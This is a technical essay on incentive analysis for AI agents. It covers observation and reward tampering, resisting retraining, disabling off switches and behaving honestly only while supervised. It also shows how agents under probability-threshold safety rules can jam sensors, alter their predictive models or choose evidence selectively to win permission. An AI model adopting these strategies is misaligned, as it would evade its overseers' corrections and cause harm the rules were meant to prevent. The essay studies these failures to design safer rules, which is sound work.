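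The path from the firmware to the user's fitness runs through the system's decision. If every path from a node to the utility runs through the agent's decision, the agent's only possible incentive to influence the node is to make it more informative. If some path bypasses the decision, the agent may gain from controlling the node directly, and may then have no incentive to keep it accurate. Most agents' beliefs affect their rewards only through the actions they choose, so these agents have an incentive to hold accurate beliefs.

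### Fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate observation tampering with a small grid world. An agent can push rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. It sees only the four cells to its upper right. Its reward depends on how many diamonds appeared in its latest view of the goal area.

Two special cells let the agent tamper with what it sees. One adds a fake diamond to the agent's view each time the agent steps on it, and the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, and trying to add a fifth clears them all. The grid contains only one real diamond. The agent gets the highest reward by filling its view with four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

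The diagram has a separate chance node for the relationship between the real contents of the grid and the agent's view. The path first action → relationship → observation → reward passes the test, so a standard reinforcement-learning agent, which maximizes the total reward it receives, may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its observations (Claim 6).

A change to this relationship counts as tampering only if it falls outside the range the designer intended. An agent that turns its head changes what it sees, for example, but stays within that range. The definition also refers to the features that matter for the task. If someone holds a picture in front of a camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but you can no longer tell from its image where the diamonds are.

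The agent also needs its observations to choose good actions, which reduces its incentive to tamper with them. With four fake diamonds in view, it cannot see where it is going. But if the reward function uses a separate camera, the agent can fake that camera's images and keep its own view clear.

One remedy is to calculate the reward from the whole history of actions and observations. According to Claim 7, some history-based reward function avoids the problem if some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The function gives reward only while the history matches that policy. In the grid, it would reward an agent that takes one step up and one step to the right, then stops. The proof is sound but has little practical use, since a designer who knew the right policy could program it directly. A useful reward function would have to reward success however the agent achieved it.

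### Rewards that depend on the belief state

The other remedy develops Hibbard's proposal to base utility on a model of the world. The reward function takes the agent's belief state, and observations matter only because they keep the beliefs accurate. This can work in the grid because the agent sees the real diamond before it can tamper, and it can clear its view later by adding a fifth fake. Training a model to predict future observations therefore encourages it to track the real diamond, and a reward function can use that information.

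But the predictive model may change through further training or tampering. Suppose the model represents 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and a later model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first format would then encourage the opposite behavior, although nothing in the world has changed. The agent's preferences have become *time-inconsistent*, meaning its later self wants something different than its present self does.

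Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of planning for this. A *TI-considering* agent, where TI stands for time-inconsistency, predicts how a changed model would alter its later actions. It evaluates the results with its present model. The diagram then contains the path

first action → later model → later action → belief under the present model → reward.

Claim 8 is that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, because a later self with a different model might act in ways the present self would judge worse. The agent could also solve this problem by changing the reward function to match the new model. Preserving the model protects it from accidents but may also lead the agent to resist useful retraining.

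A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its present model would choose all its later actions. In its diagram, no path leads from an action through a later model to a reward. According to Claim 9, this agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model, so it neither tampers with the model nor resists retraining. Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is *private*, meaning that it and its beliefs affect the world only through the agent's actions. Claim 9 also requires the agent to assume that its later selves will not treat their new models as evidence about the world.

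Claim 9 does not guarantee that the agent will do its task, because the reward function still has to interpret the belief state correctly. If it wrongly counts some belief states as success, the agent can earn reward by reaching them, without tampering with its sensors or its model. A stable model makes correct interpretation possible in principle, because the same belief keeps the same meaning, but someone still has to work out that meaning. This is difficult when the belief state is a long list of unlabeled numbers, as it may be in a large neural network.

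The beliefs must also contain the relevant information. Training a model to predict observations does not push it to represent progress on the task if no possible observation would reveal that progress. The reward function can help by giving reward only when success is clear, which encourages the agent to produce evidence of success. Everitt and colleagues leave experimental tests of these ideas to later work.

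*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) takes a different approach, using a small formal model of an agent that cares for someone. The agent can tamper with observations by, for example, falsifying a report or hiding an observation. The training measure depends on the real condition of the person receiving care, and a theorem gives the share of the training signal that can depend on reports without the method failing. The method removes the incentive to falsify reports without requiring the trainer to interpret the agent's beliefs, but the trainer has to know the person's real condition.

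### Tampering with the reward function

Claims 1 to 5 concern tampering with the program that calculates the reward. In this version of the grid, the program wrongly rewards rocks at first, a visit to the user corrects it, and the agent can step on cells that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and 1. A standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the program (Claim 1), and in this grid it sets both rewards to 1 and collects everything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that an agent might work this out even if it never had a chance to tamper during training. One solution is for the agent to judge future states by its current reward function. A TI-considering agent may then have an instrumental goal to preserve the reward function, but not to change it (Claim 2), so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. A TI-ignoring agent has no goal of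 influencing the reward function (Claim 3), so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. The agent can also treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it (Claim 4), or use the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy (Claim 5). In both cases, it can gain only by making the feedback or updates more informative, but it might forcefully interrogate the user to achieve this. Claims 2 to 5 assume that the reward function or feedback does not directly affect the world and that rewards do not depend on it in unintended ways. Claims 2, 4 and 5 also assume that it provides no information about how the world will change.

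### Agents that don't count later rewards

Tampering often takes more than one step, as when the agent in the grid collects fake diamonds before it walks to the goal. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) prevents later rewards from encouraging earlier steps. Ordinary training encourages an agent to maximize its present reward plus all its later rewards. MONA counts only the present reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to.

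The paper compares the causal influence diagrams of an ordinary agent and an agent trained with MONA. At each step, the ordinary agent has an incentive to control all current and later states and rewards. The MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, the current reward and the overseer's approval, so it gains nothing by preparing to tamper with a later reward, even if it knows how. Because the approval replaces the later rewards, the agent can still learn long plans, but only ones that the overseer expects to work.

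Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. One is a grid world in which the agent is supposed to score with one block but can instead cover a camera and score twice. In another, a language model writes tests for a program and then the program itself. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. MONA prevented the multi-step tampering in all three.

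MONA does not prevent an agent from gaining a reward with a single bad action, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. The agent may also fail to learn good strategies that the overseer does not understand. The MONA paper does not recommend using the method to train current systems, on the grounds that the risks it addresses are still limited.

### When something can override the agent's actions

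In the models above, the agent carries out whatever action it chooses, but a prohibition can block that action. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, model this with a *modified-action Markov decision process*. It has the usual states, actions and rewards, plus a function that determines which action the agent carries out, given its policy and the state. A simple example of such a function is a rule that permits only some actions in each state.

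An agent can get around such a rule in two ways. It can steer toward states where the rule is less restrictive, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call a reason to do this an *adversarial state incentive*. It can also choose a policy that avoids triggering the rule in the current state, and they call a reason to do this an *adversarial policy incentive*.

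Whether an agent learns to do either depends on its learning method. An evolution strategy tries out whole policies and favors those that earn more, so it can learn both. Q-learning estimates the value of a state by assuming the agent will take the best action there, even if the rule would block it. An agent trained this way acts as if the rule did not exist and has neither incentive. Sarsa has two versions. Virtual Sarsa values the next state using the action the agent's policy chooses, and it behaves like Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, so the agent learns to avoid states where it will be blocked but ignores the rule in its current state.

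One experiment gave the agent a choice between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. In the simulation, it earned 0 for honest work and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it earned 2 and 3. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation and aborted the real task, for a reward of −3, if the policy exploited the flaw there. To ensure exploration, the experiment reversed the agent's choice of setting 10% of the time. All 100 training runs produced the same policies:

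| Learning method | Chosen setting | Behavior in the simulation | Intended behavior in reality | Reward in the chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits the flaw | exploits the flaw | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits the flaw | exploits the flaw | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | works honestly | exploits the flaw | 3 |

The evolution strategy found the policy that earns the most reward, which appears honest in the simulation but, in reality, exploits the flaw in the reward. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the low-scoring agents may be preferable because they make this flaw obvious to the supervisor.

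Agents that ignore interventions on their actions can also harm themselves. In two grid worlds, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not disable an off switch, but they drank whisky that made their later actions partly random. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An agent that takes account of changes to its actions will avoid both harm to itself and interference from its supervisor, unless the designer represents the two differently.

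### The diagram for a belief-dependent prohibition

Langlois and Everitt's rule depends on the state and the policy, and the reward-tampering study has no rule that blocks actions. The diagram for a rule based on the agent's own probability of harm is therefore an inference from these two models, applied to the job and the sensor.

The agent first reads the sensor, jams it or changes its own predictive model. The harm probability q depends on the reading, the model and what the agent remembers doing. The agent then proposes to run the job. The rule compares q with τ = 0.1 and determines whether the job really runs. If it does, the agent gains 0.1, and the owner may lose their data. This produces two paths:

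first action → sensor → reading → q → permission → job runs → benefit

first action → model → q → permission → job runs → benefit

Both paths bypass the agent's second decision. Without the rule, q could affect the benefit only by changing what the agent chose to do, so the agent's only possible reason to influence q would be to make it more informative. The rule adds a path on which a low q is useful whether or not it is accurate.

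Only the rule agent can gain from this path. For the preference agent, the harm is also a utility node, so a false q would lead it to run jobs whose harm outweighs their benefit.

Under the formal definition in *Agent Incentives*, the incentive is present if the agent's payoff would change when its best plan stayed the same but X took the value it would have had after some other choice. Suppose the rule agent's best plan is to jam the sensor so that q always falls to 0.022, which earns it 0.1. If q instead varied as it does after an honest reading, the agent would have permission 68% of the time and earn 0.068 on average. Since the two payoffs differ, influencing q is an instrumental goal.

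*The Veto Variable* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who enforce limits on an AI system. It states that an agent has a "formally derived" incentive to modify an enforcement process that stands between it and its goal. The diagrams show only that the agent may have this incentive. Whether it does depends on whether it can modify the process and what it would lose by trying.

The rule also breaks the assumption behind Claims 8 and 9 that a private model affects the world only through the actions the agent chooses. Under a prohibition, the model also determines which of those actions the rule allows, so Claim 9 doesn't automatically apply to a belief-dependent rule.

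Some learning methods would still remove the incentive. Jamming the sensor earns nothing by itself, so an agent trained with MONA would do it only if the overseer approved. Q-learning would treat the job as available whatever q was, so it would assign no advantage to lowering q. But neither agent would have its own reason to read the sensor honestly, since an honest reading also earns reward only by leading to permission. MONA's overseer could approve of reading the sensor, while a Q-learning agent might keep proposing a job that the rule blocked. The convergence proof for Q-learning would also not strictly apply, because it requires the agent to carry out every action in every state infinitely often, and the rule prevents the agent from running the job at q = 0.3.

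### A sensor stuck on "safe"

A sensor stuck on "safe" gets the agent permission to run the job only if the updater (whatever calculates q) does not account for the fault. In that case q is 0.022 every time, so the job always runs and does harm 30% of the time. If the updater does account for the fault, q stays at 0.3 and the rule forbids the job.

The unaware updater follows Bayes' rule correctly, but with the wrong model of the sensor. It expects to see "danger" 32% of the time but never sees it.

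An updater might instead suspect a fault without being certain. If it assigns probability j to the sensor being stuck, a "safe" reading gives

q = (0.015 + 0.285j) / (0.68 + 0.32j).

This stays at or below 0.1 if j is at most about 0.21. The rule would therefore permit the job even if the updater assigned a one-in-five probability to the reading being worthless.

Repeated readings can expose the fault. Suppose the agent faces a series of independent jobs like this one, never learns whether earlier jobs did harm, and starts with a 1% suspicion that the sensor is stuck. Each "safe" reading multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 / 0.68, or about 1.47. The rule permits the first nine jobs and forbids the tenth, when the agent's suspicion has reached about 25%. By then, the probability that at least one job has destroyed someone's data is 96%.

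An agent that jams the sensor knows it has done so. To get permission, it would have to change the model that interprets the reading, make its later self forget the jamming, or rely on a separate updater that never had information about the jamming.

### Whose model, and from what time

Designers of a belief-dependent rule must therefore decide which model calculates q. If the rule uses whatever model the agent has when it acts, a TI-considering agent can gain by changing that model in advance. For example, the agent could reset the starting probability of harm to 0.1, knowing beforehand that the job would then run every time and do harm 30% of the time.

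This reverses the incentive in Claim 8. With a belief-based reward, the agent judges later outcomes by its present model, so a different model might lead its later self to do worse by that standard. Here, the benefit of the job is always 0.1, whatever a model predicts, so changing the model can increase what the agent gets. The agent may still want to preserve a model that is already lenient. If its model gave a harm probability of 0.05 and the designers planned to raise it to 0.2 by retraining, the agent would gain by preventing the retraining.

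Even a change of format could make the rule permit a job that the agent believes is probably harmful. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the job is harmful and its belief state lists the probability of harm first, as (0.9, 0.1). If a new model lists the probabilities in the opposite order and the rule still uses the first number, it will take the probability of harm to be 0.1 and permit the job.

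The designers could instead have today's model judge all future acts. This would remove the path to permission through the later model, so resetting that model's starting probability would achieve nothing. Jamming the sensor would also achieve nothing if today's model included the effects of jamming, because q would stay at 0.3. A plan-level limit applied in advance would have a similar effect, since today's model can already predict that jamming the sensor and running the job has a 30% chance of causing harm.

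If today's model did not include jamming, a stuck sensor would still make the rule unreliable. But an agent that planned with the same model would have no reason to jam the sensor, because it would expect a jammed sensor to read "safe" 68% of the time, just like a working one. An agent tampers deliberately only if the model it uses to predict the benefits of tampering differs from the model used to calculate q.

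If the rule uses today's model, it cannot benefit from a better one. The agent can still update its beliefs from new observations, but only in ways that today's model allows. If that model wrongly put the harm probability at 0.05 and retraining would correct it to 0.2, the rule would continue to permit the job.

A TI-ignoring agent is a compromise. The rule uses the latest model, so retraining takes effect, but the agent plans as if its present model would calculate q at every later step. It then has no reason to change the model or to prevent others from changing it. This works only if the agent's planner treats a blocked action as a change to its choices that it should ignore. If the planner treats the block as part of how the world works, the diagram again has a path through the later model, which can give the agent a reason to interfere with that model. The off-switch and whisky examples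 raised the same question of representation. Ignoring future models also doesn't prevent accidental changes that make the rule too lenient.

A guardrail with its own predictor avoids some of these problems, because the agent's model no longer determines what is permitted. The agent can still tamper with the guardrail's observations without blinding itself, like the agent in the grid with a separate camera. The predictor may also have its own incentives. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* considers a question-answering system that earns a reward for correct answers. If people trust it, its prediction that a company will go bankrupt could cause the bankruptcy. A harm predictor rewarded for accuracy could likewise gain by influencing what happens, since its estimate determines whether the job runs.

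One proposed solution is a *counterfactual oracle*, which randomly picks one of two modes. In the first, people read the answer, and the system always receives a reward of 0. In the second, nobody reads the answer, and the reward depends on whether the answer was right. The system therefore never has both a reason and the ability to influence the world. If a guardrail worked this way, its estimate could not block the job in the second mode. The designers would have to let some jobs run without its protection or find another way to learn whether they were harmful.

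## Choosing what evidence to gather when a rule depends on belief

An agent under a belief-dependent rule can also gain without tampering with anything, by choosing which evidence to gather. *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* (Rabin, 1995) compares how an agent with moral preferences and one bound by moral rules would make this choice: "People pursue preferences; they seek to circumvent constraints." A shopper always wants to know more about how food will taste, but she may not want to know whether its production hurts farm workers, because she might then have to give it up.

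Rabin reissued the paper in 2019 without revising its arguments, and the *European Economic Review* has published a later version, *Moral constraints and self-serving beliefs* (Rabin, 2026). The 1995 text contains the full model.

### Two agents that act alike at every fixed belief

Each agent decides whether to do something that is worth v to it, where v is between 0 and 1. The activity causes a harm of size 1 with probability q. An agent that does nothing gets 0. If it acts, its utility is

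preference agent: v − q

rule agent: v − g(q), where g(q) = 0 if q ≤ y, and g(q) = 1 if q > y.

The penalty g represents the prohibition, and any penalty larger than v would have the same effect. The preference agent acts when q is at most v, and the rule agent acts when q is at most y, so they make the same choice at every belief exactly when y = v (Lemma 1). The job and sensor example meets this condition because y and v are both 0.1.

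An observer who always knew q could not tell these two agents apart. Rabin thinks this may have misled economists. The best laboratory experiments on fairness give people a clear choice between their own gain and someone else's, which leaves them little room to choose their evidence. If people are rule agents, such experiments overstate how much morality restrains them elsewhere. A designer who tests a machine by telling it the probability of harm could make the same mistake.

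The agents differ when they can gather evidence before they act. Rabin describes a source of evidence by f, the probability distribution over the values that q might take afterwards. Conservation of expected evidence requires these values to average q0. Let x(f) be the probability that the agent acts after seeing the evidence, z(f) the probability that it acts and causes harm, and c(f) the cost of the evidence. The expected utilities are

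preference agent: x(f) · v − z(f) − c(f)

rule agent: x(f) · v − c(f).

Only the preference agent counts z(f).

### When all evidence is free

Rabin first supposes that an agent can have any evidence it likes without giving anything up, provided its beliefs still average q0. Proposition 1 gives each agent's choice.

The preference agent learns the truth, because it expects more from doing so than from any evidence that might leave it uncertain. If evidence left it with a belief q strictly between 0 and 1 and it could then learn the truth, it would act only if the activity was harmless, and would expect (1 − q) · v. Without the truth, it would act if q was at most v and expect v − q, which is lower by q · (1 − v). (Rabin's printed proof omits the factor q, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) If q was above v, it would not act and would earn 0, which is also lower. The agent therefore acts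 with probability 1 − q0 and never causes harm.

The rule agent has nothing to gain from evidence if q0 is at most v, since it may already act. It then always acts and causes harm with probability q0. If q0 is above v, let p be the probability that the evidence leaves q at or below v. In those cases q is at most v, and in all others it is at most 1. Since the average must be q0,

q0 ≤ p · v + (1 − p) · 1, which gives p ≤ (1 − q0) / (1 − v).

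The agent reaches this limit only if q is exactly v whenever it may act and exactly 1 whenever it may not, so it chooses evidence that leads to one of these two values. It then acts with probability (1 − q0) / (1 − v), and a fraction v of those actions cause harm.

In the running example, the preference agent runs the job 70% of the time. The rule agent runs it 0.7 / 0.9 = 77.8% of the time and destroys the data 7.8% of the time. The ideal sensor for the rule agent reads "safe" for every harmless job and for 26% of harmful ones. It is right 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the original sensor, but the agent prefers it because every error lets the agent run the job.

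| Agent and evidence | q0 | Job runs | Harm occurs | Agent's benefit | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule agent, 95% sensor only | 0.3 | 68% | 1.5% | 0.068 | 0.053 |
| Preference agent, free choice | 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Rule agent, free choice | 0.3 | 77.8% | 7.8% | 0.078 | 0 |
| Preference agent, free choice | 0.05 | 95% | 0% | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Rule agent, free choice | 0.05 | 100% | 5% | 0.100 | 0.050 |

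The zero in the third row arises because the rule agent runs the job only at q = 0.1, where the benefit exactly equals the expected harm. The evidence gets the agent permission to run the job, but the agent and the owner of the data are together no better off than if the agent had gathered no evidence and left the job alone.

At q0 = 0.05, the rule agent does not read the 95% sensor. If it did, it would lose permission 9.5% of the time, so it would give up as much as 0.0095 to avoid a reading. The preference agent would give up as much as 0.038 to get the same reading.

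As long as the agent's beliefs are accurate, the rule still limits the agent's probability of doing harm in any one job to at most τ, because it never acts when q is above τ. Even a plan-level limit of 0.1 would permit the rule agent's plan, because the plan's total risk is 7.8%.

A lower threshold would help if good evidence were available. With τ = 0.01 and a free choice of evidence, the agent would run the job 70.7% of the time and cause harm 0.7% of the time. The lower threshold would prevent most of the harm, and the agent would lose little. But if the agent had only the 95% sensor, q would never fall below 0.022, so the agent could never run the job.

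### Choosing when to stop

Few agents can get a sensor with exactly the errors they want, but they may not need one if they can repeat an ordinary test and choose when to stop. Rabin points out that any stopping rule produces some distribution of final beliefs, so his model covers this case too.

Suppose the agent has the sensor that is right 60% of the time, and its readings are free and independent. The agent starts at q0 = 0.3, where one "safe" reading is not enough to permit the job. Each "safe" reading multiplies the odds of harm by 2/3, and each "danger" reading multiplies them by 3/2. Once "safe" readings outnumber "danger" readings by four, q is 0.078 and the agent may run the job, so it keeps taking readings until then.

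"Safe" readings will eventually lead by four if the job is harmless, and will do so with probability (2/3)^4, or about 20%, if it is harmful. So the agent runs the job 76% of the time and causes harm 5.9% of the time. It reports every reading and updates correctly on each one, but it biases the outcome by stopping when q is low and continuing when q is high.

### When evidence has a cost

With free evidence, the rule agent acts more often than the preference agent. Rabin gives an example in which costs reverse this. The activity is worth 0.5, and q0 is just above 0.5, so neither agent may act at first. One test is free but weak. It leaves q slightly below 0.5 with probability 1/4 and slightly above it with probability 3/4. The other test reveals the truth and costs 0.2. (The reissued text prints the same symbol for both costs, but the calculation shows which is which.)

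| Test | Preference agent's payoff | Rule agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Weak and free | about 0 | 0.125 |
| Complete, at a cost of 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The preference agent pays to learn the truth, acts half the time and causes no harm. The rule agent takes the free test and acts only a quarter of the time, but about half of its actions cause harm.

Proposition 2 shows that the comparison of harm holds for every set of tests and costs: the rule agent is never less likely to cause harm than the preference agent. The proof needs only the two utility formulas. Suppose the preference agent chooses f1 and the rule agent chooses f2. The preference agent's gain from having f1 instead of f2 is

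[rule agent's gain from having f1 instead of f2] + z(f2) − z(f1).

The whole expression can't be negative, because the preference agent chose f1. The part in brackets can't be positive, because the rule agent chose f2. So z(f2) must be at least z(f1).

This result depends on the threshold being equal to the benefit. If the job is worth 0.1, no evidence is available and q0 is 0.05, a preference agent runs the job and causes harm 5% of the time. A rule with τ = 0.01 would forbid the job. A designer who sets a strict threshold may therefore get less harm from a rule agent, but the rule would also forbid some jobs that are worth the risk.

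Loosening the threshold can make the agent run the job less often and cause more harm. Suppose the job is worth 0.1 and q0 is 0.3. One free test leaves q at 0.15 or 0.45 with equal probability, and another test reveals the truth but reduces the agent's payoff by 0.05. Under a threshold of 0.1, the free test can't bring q low enough, so the rule agent uses the second test, runs the job 70% of the time and does no harm. If the threshold rises to 0.2, the free test can bring q low enough, so the agent uses it instead. It then runs the job only 50% of the time and causes harm 7.5% of the time.

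The same switch occurs if the value of the job also rises to 0.2. This is a counterexample to part of Rabin's Proposition 3, which states that either agent acts at least as often when the activity is worth more to it. His proof treats the chance of acting after each test as fixed, but in his model the rule agent's threshold rises with the benefit, which can change that chance. The claim holds for the preference agent.

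### The shape of the payoff

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict a defendant. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict if she comes to believe the chance is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but must report its result honestly. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time.

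The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. It implicates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants, and exactly half of those are guilty. The judge therefore convicts 60% of the time. She knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but she is still right to convict the defendants it implicates and acquit the rest.

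The rule agent is in the prosecutor's position, except that it must meet a threshold instead of persuading a judge. Both calculations divide the initial probability by the required one. For the prosecutor's probability of guilt this is 0.3 / 0.5, and for the agent's probability of safety it is 0.7 / 0.9.

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve such problems with a graph of the payoff at each belief. Evidence replaces one belief with several possible ones that average to it. If there are two possible results, the expected payoff is the height, at the original belief, of the straight line between the two corresponding points on the graph. Their Proposition 1 shows that for any set of beliefs that averages to the original, some evidence can produce it, so an agent free to choose its evidence can use any such line.

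The best payoff the agent can reach is the height, at its current belief, of the graph's *concave envelope*, which is the lowest curve that never falls below the graph and never bends upward. Evidence is useful at a given belief only if the envelope is higher than the graph there.

For the preference agent, the graph falls from 0.1 at q = 0 to zero at q = 0.1 and stays there. Its envelope is a straight line from 0.1 at q = 0 to zero at q = 1. Both ends of this line represent certainty, so the agent wants to learn the truth. For the rule agent, the graph stays at 0.1 up to q = 0.1 and then drops to zero. Its envelope is flat up to q = 0.1, then slopes down to zero at q = 1. The slope starts at the threshold, so the agent wants its belief to land there.

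| q0 | Preference agent without evidence | Preference agent with the best evidence | Rule agent without evidence | Rule agent with the best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.078 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.044 |

The graph also shows why the two agents differ. For any fixed action, the preference agent's expected payoff is a straight line in q: running the job gives 0.1 − q, and leaving it gives 0. The agent chooses the higher payoff at each belief, so its graph can only bend upward, which means free evidence never lowers its expected payoff. At q = 0.1, running the job is worth nothing to the preference agent, so it loses nothing by stopping there. The job is still worth the full 0.1 to the rule agent when it loses permission to run it, so its payoff drops suddenly to 0. This drop can make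 some evidence worth avoiding even for a rule agent that reasons correctly.

Making the rule gradual does not solve the problem. Suppose the agent may always run the job if q is at most 0.05, and the chance of permission falls steadily to zero at q = 0.15. The payoff no longer jumps, but it is still flat at first and then falls. An agent that starts at 0.05 still avoids evidence, and one that starts at 0.3 looks for evidence that leaves it at exactly 0.05. The second agent causes harm 3.7% of the time. To remove the incentive, the designer would have to make the agent's payoff fall with the expected harm even when the job is permitted.

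The same method applies to rewards that depend on belief. A reward of 1 − q for believing that all is well has a straight graph, so evidence doesn't change its expected value and the agent has no reason to seek or avoid it. Molloy's reward for certainty bends upward, so the agent wants the whole truth. Reversing the sign makes it bend downward, so the agent wants no evidence. The shape of the reward determines these preferences, whatever the agent's initial belief q0. Under a prohibition, however, the same agent avoids evidence when q0 is below the threshold and seeks it when q0 is above.

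Rabin leaves self-image and guilt out of his model, though he thinks people often behave well so they can think well of themselves. That motive is closer to a belief-dependent reward. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews economic models that treat a person's identity as a set of beliefs about their own core traits.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also identify two common features of the best evidence. The judge is certain that the defendant is innocent when she acquits, and indifferent between the verdicts when she convicts. Likewise, the rule agent is certain of harm whenever it may not act, and exactly at the threshold whenever it may. An auditor could therefore look for permitted actions whose harm probabilities cluster just below τ. Such a cluster wouldn't prove that the agent had chosen its evidence selectively, because an honest agent might also stop gathering evidence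 once it had enough, if gathering more took effort.

A Bayesian looking for reasons not to give to a homeless person stops looking as soon as giving seems unnecessary, so she is more likely to become certain that he needs her help than that he doesn't. Rabin considers this unrealistic and suspects that people's beliefs usually lean toward their own interests. A model of this bias would have to let beliefs change in ways that the evidence does not justify.

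Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) extend the envelope method to cases where the cost of evidence is proportional to how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty.

### Why more evidence can lead to more harm

More freedom to choose its evidence makes a preference agent safer but can make a rule agent less safe. Proposition 4 shows that, compared with any more limited set, a free choice of all evidence gives the lowest probability of harm for a preference agent and the highest for a rule agent. In the running example, both agents cause harm 1.5% of the time if they have only the 95% sensor. With a free choice, the preference agent's figure falls to zero and the rule agent's rises to 7.8%.

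Rabin illustrates this with two religions that have the same values. Half of the people who ask for a dollar deserve it. Giving to them does 4 units of good, and giving to the others does 1 unit of harm. Keeping the dollar is worth 1 unit to its owner, so a believer must give if the probability that the person asking deserves it is above 0.4. Followers of the dogmatic religion must judge only by one visible sign, which is right with probability γ, while followers of the liberal religion must consider anything relevant.

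Followers of the liberal religion start at 0.5 and look for evidence that lowers the probability to 0.4. Rabin calculates that they succeed 80% of the time and give the other 20% of the time, for an average benefit of 1.6. But these figures imply an average belief of 0.52, while conservation of expected evidence requires 0.5. The correct probabilities are 5/6 and 1/6, and the average benefit is 1.5, the same as if the followers learned nothing and always gave.

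The dogmatic religion achieves 2.5γ if γ is at least 0.6. If the sign is less reliable, its followers always give and also achieve 1.5. Rabin concludes that the dogmatic religion is better when γ exceeds 0.64, but with the corrected figure it is better whenever γ exceeds 0.6, and never worse. The example is extreme because it assumes that the liberal believers can find any evidence they want. With a narrower choice, they might learn something useful while looking for an excuse.

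Rabin also asks how outsiders could improve a rule agent's behavior without knowing more than it does. Making evidence available may achieve nothing, since an agent that already has permission to act can choose not to look, but making the evidence unavoidable can work. For example, at q0 = 0.05, an agent would read the 95% sensor if the penalty for leaving it unread were more than 0.0095, and the chance of harm would fall from 5% to 0.25%. Neither measure would change the behavior of someone indifferent to morality, and a preference agent would already have read a free sensor. Charities may be relying on the same effect when they show donors a picture of a child, even though donors learn nothing new from it.

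Another approach is to have the agent investigate the question before it knows whether the answer will matter to it. Suppose that, at q0 = 0.05, the rule agent values learning the truth at 0.001 out of curiosity. If the job came up, knowing the truth would lower its expected payoff by 0.005, because it would lose permission 5% of the time. It therefore investigates if the chance of being offered the job is below 20%. This works only if the agent can't later forget or reverse what it has learned.

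### A duty to inquire

All these results assume that the agent either does not notice how it selects evidence or does not mind. Rabin doubts that people knowingly avoid evidence so that they can feel justified. He therefore adds a third agent, which may act only if q is at most v and it has gathered the evidence that a preference agent would have gathered. This agent acts and causes harm exactly as often as the preference agent (Lemma 2), because the two have the same evidence and act alike at every belief.

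The lemma is correct, but it follows mostly from the definition, and Rabin calls his own approach tautological. Awareness alone may not be enough to stop real people from distorting their beliefs either. In experiments with over 9,000 participants, *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* found that 30% preferred to limit their ability to distort their beliefs, while over 40% preferred to enable it.

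Designers will find it hard to write a duty that the agent can't satisfy with useless evidence. Suppose the rule requires the agent to consult a sensor before it runs the job, but lets the agent choose which one. At q0 = 0.05, it can pick a sensor that is right 60% of the time. Even a "danger" reading raises q to only 0.073, so the agent always keeps its permission to run the job and still causes harm 5% of the time.

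If evidence took no time or money to gather, a duty to use all available evidence would close this gap, because the agent would have to read the 95% sensor as well and could not stop after a lucky run of readings. But most evidence does take time or money, so the duty needs a limit. The preference agent would read the 95% sensor at any cost below 0.038, which includes the value of the harm a reading prevents. To set the same limit, the designer has to say how bad the harm is compared with the value of the job. A full duty to inquire therefore gives up much of the advantage that Moss and colleagues saw in thresholds.

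The agent may also avoid finding out what evidence exists. Rabin describes someone who feels obliged to use evidence that is plainly available, but not to find out whether there is any. Suppose q0 is 0.05 and there is a 50% chance that a 95% sensor is in the next room. A preference agent would expect to gain 0.019 by checking, but an agent with a duty to read any sensor it finds would expect to lose about 0.005, so the duty leads it not to check.

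The same problem arises in law. Rabin notes that a company can be guilty of negligence if it deliberately avoided available information that its product was harmful. But according to a 1995 article he cites, US companies had to report any harm they knew about but did not have to test every potentially harmful chemical their workers were exposed to. Under such rules, a company that runs fewer tests has less to report.

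Making the agent register its tests in advance would stop it from changing its plans in response to the results, but it could still gain an advantage by choosing the design of the tests. Kamenica and Gentzkow give registered medical trials as an example of the commitment that their model assumes, so the advantage in their model arises even with registration. They also prove that a prosecutor who has chosen the most advantageous investigation never wants to gather more evidence afterwards, whatever the result.

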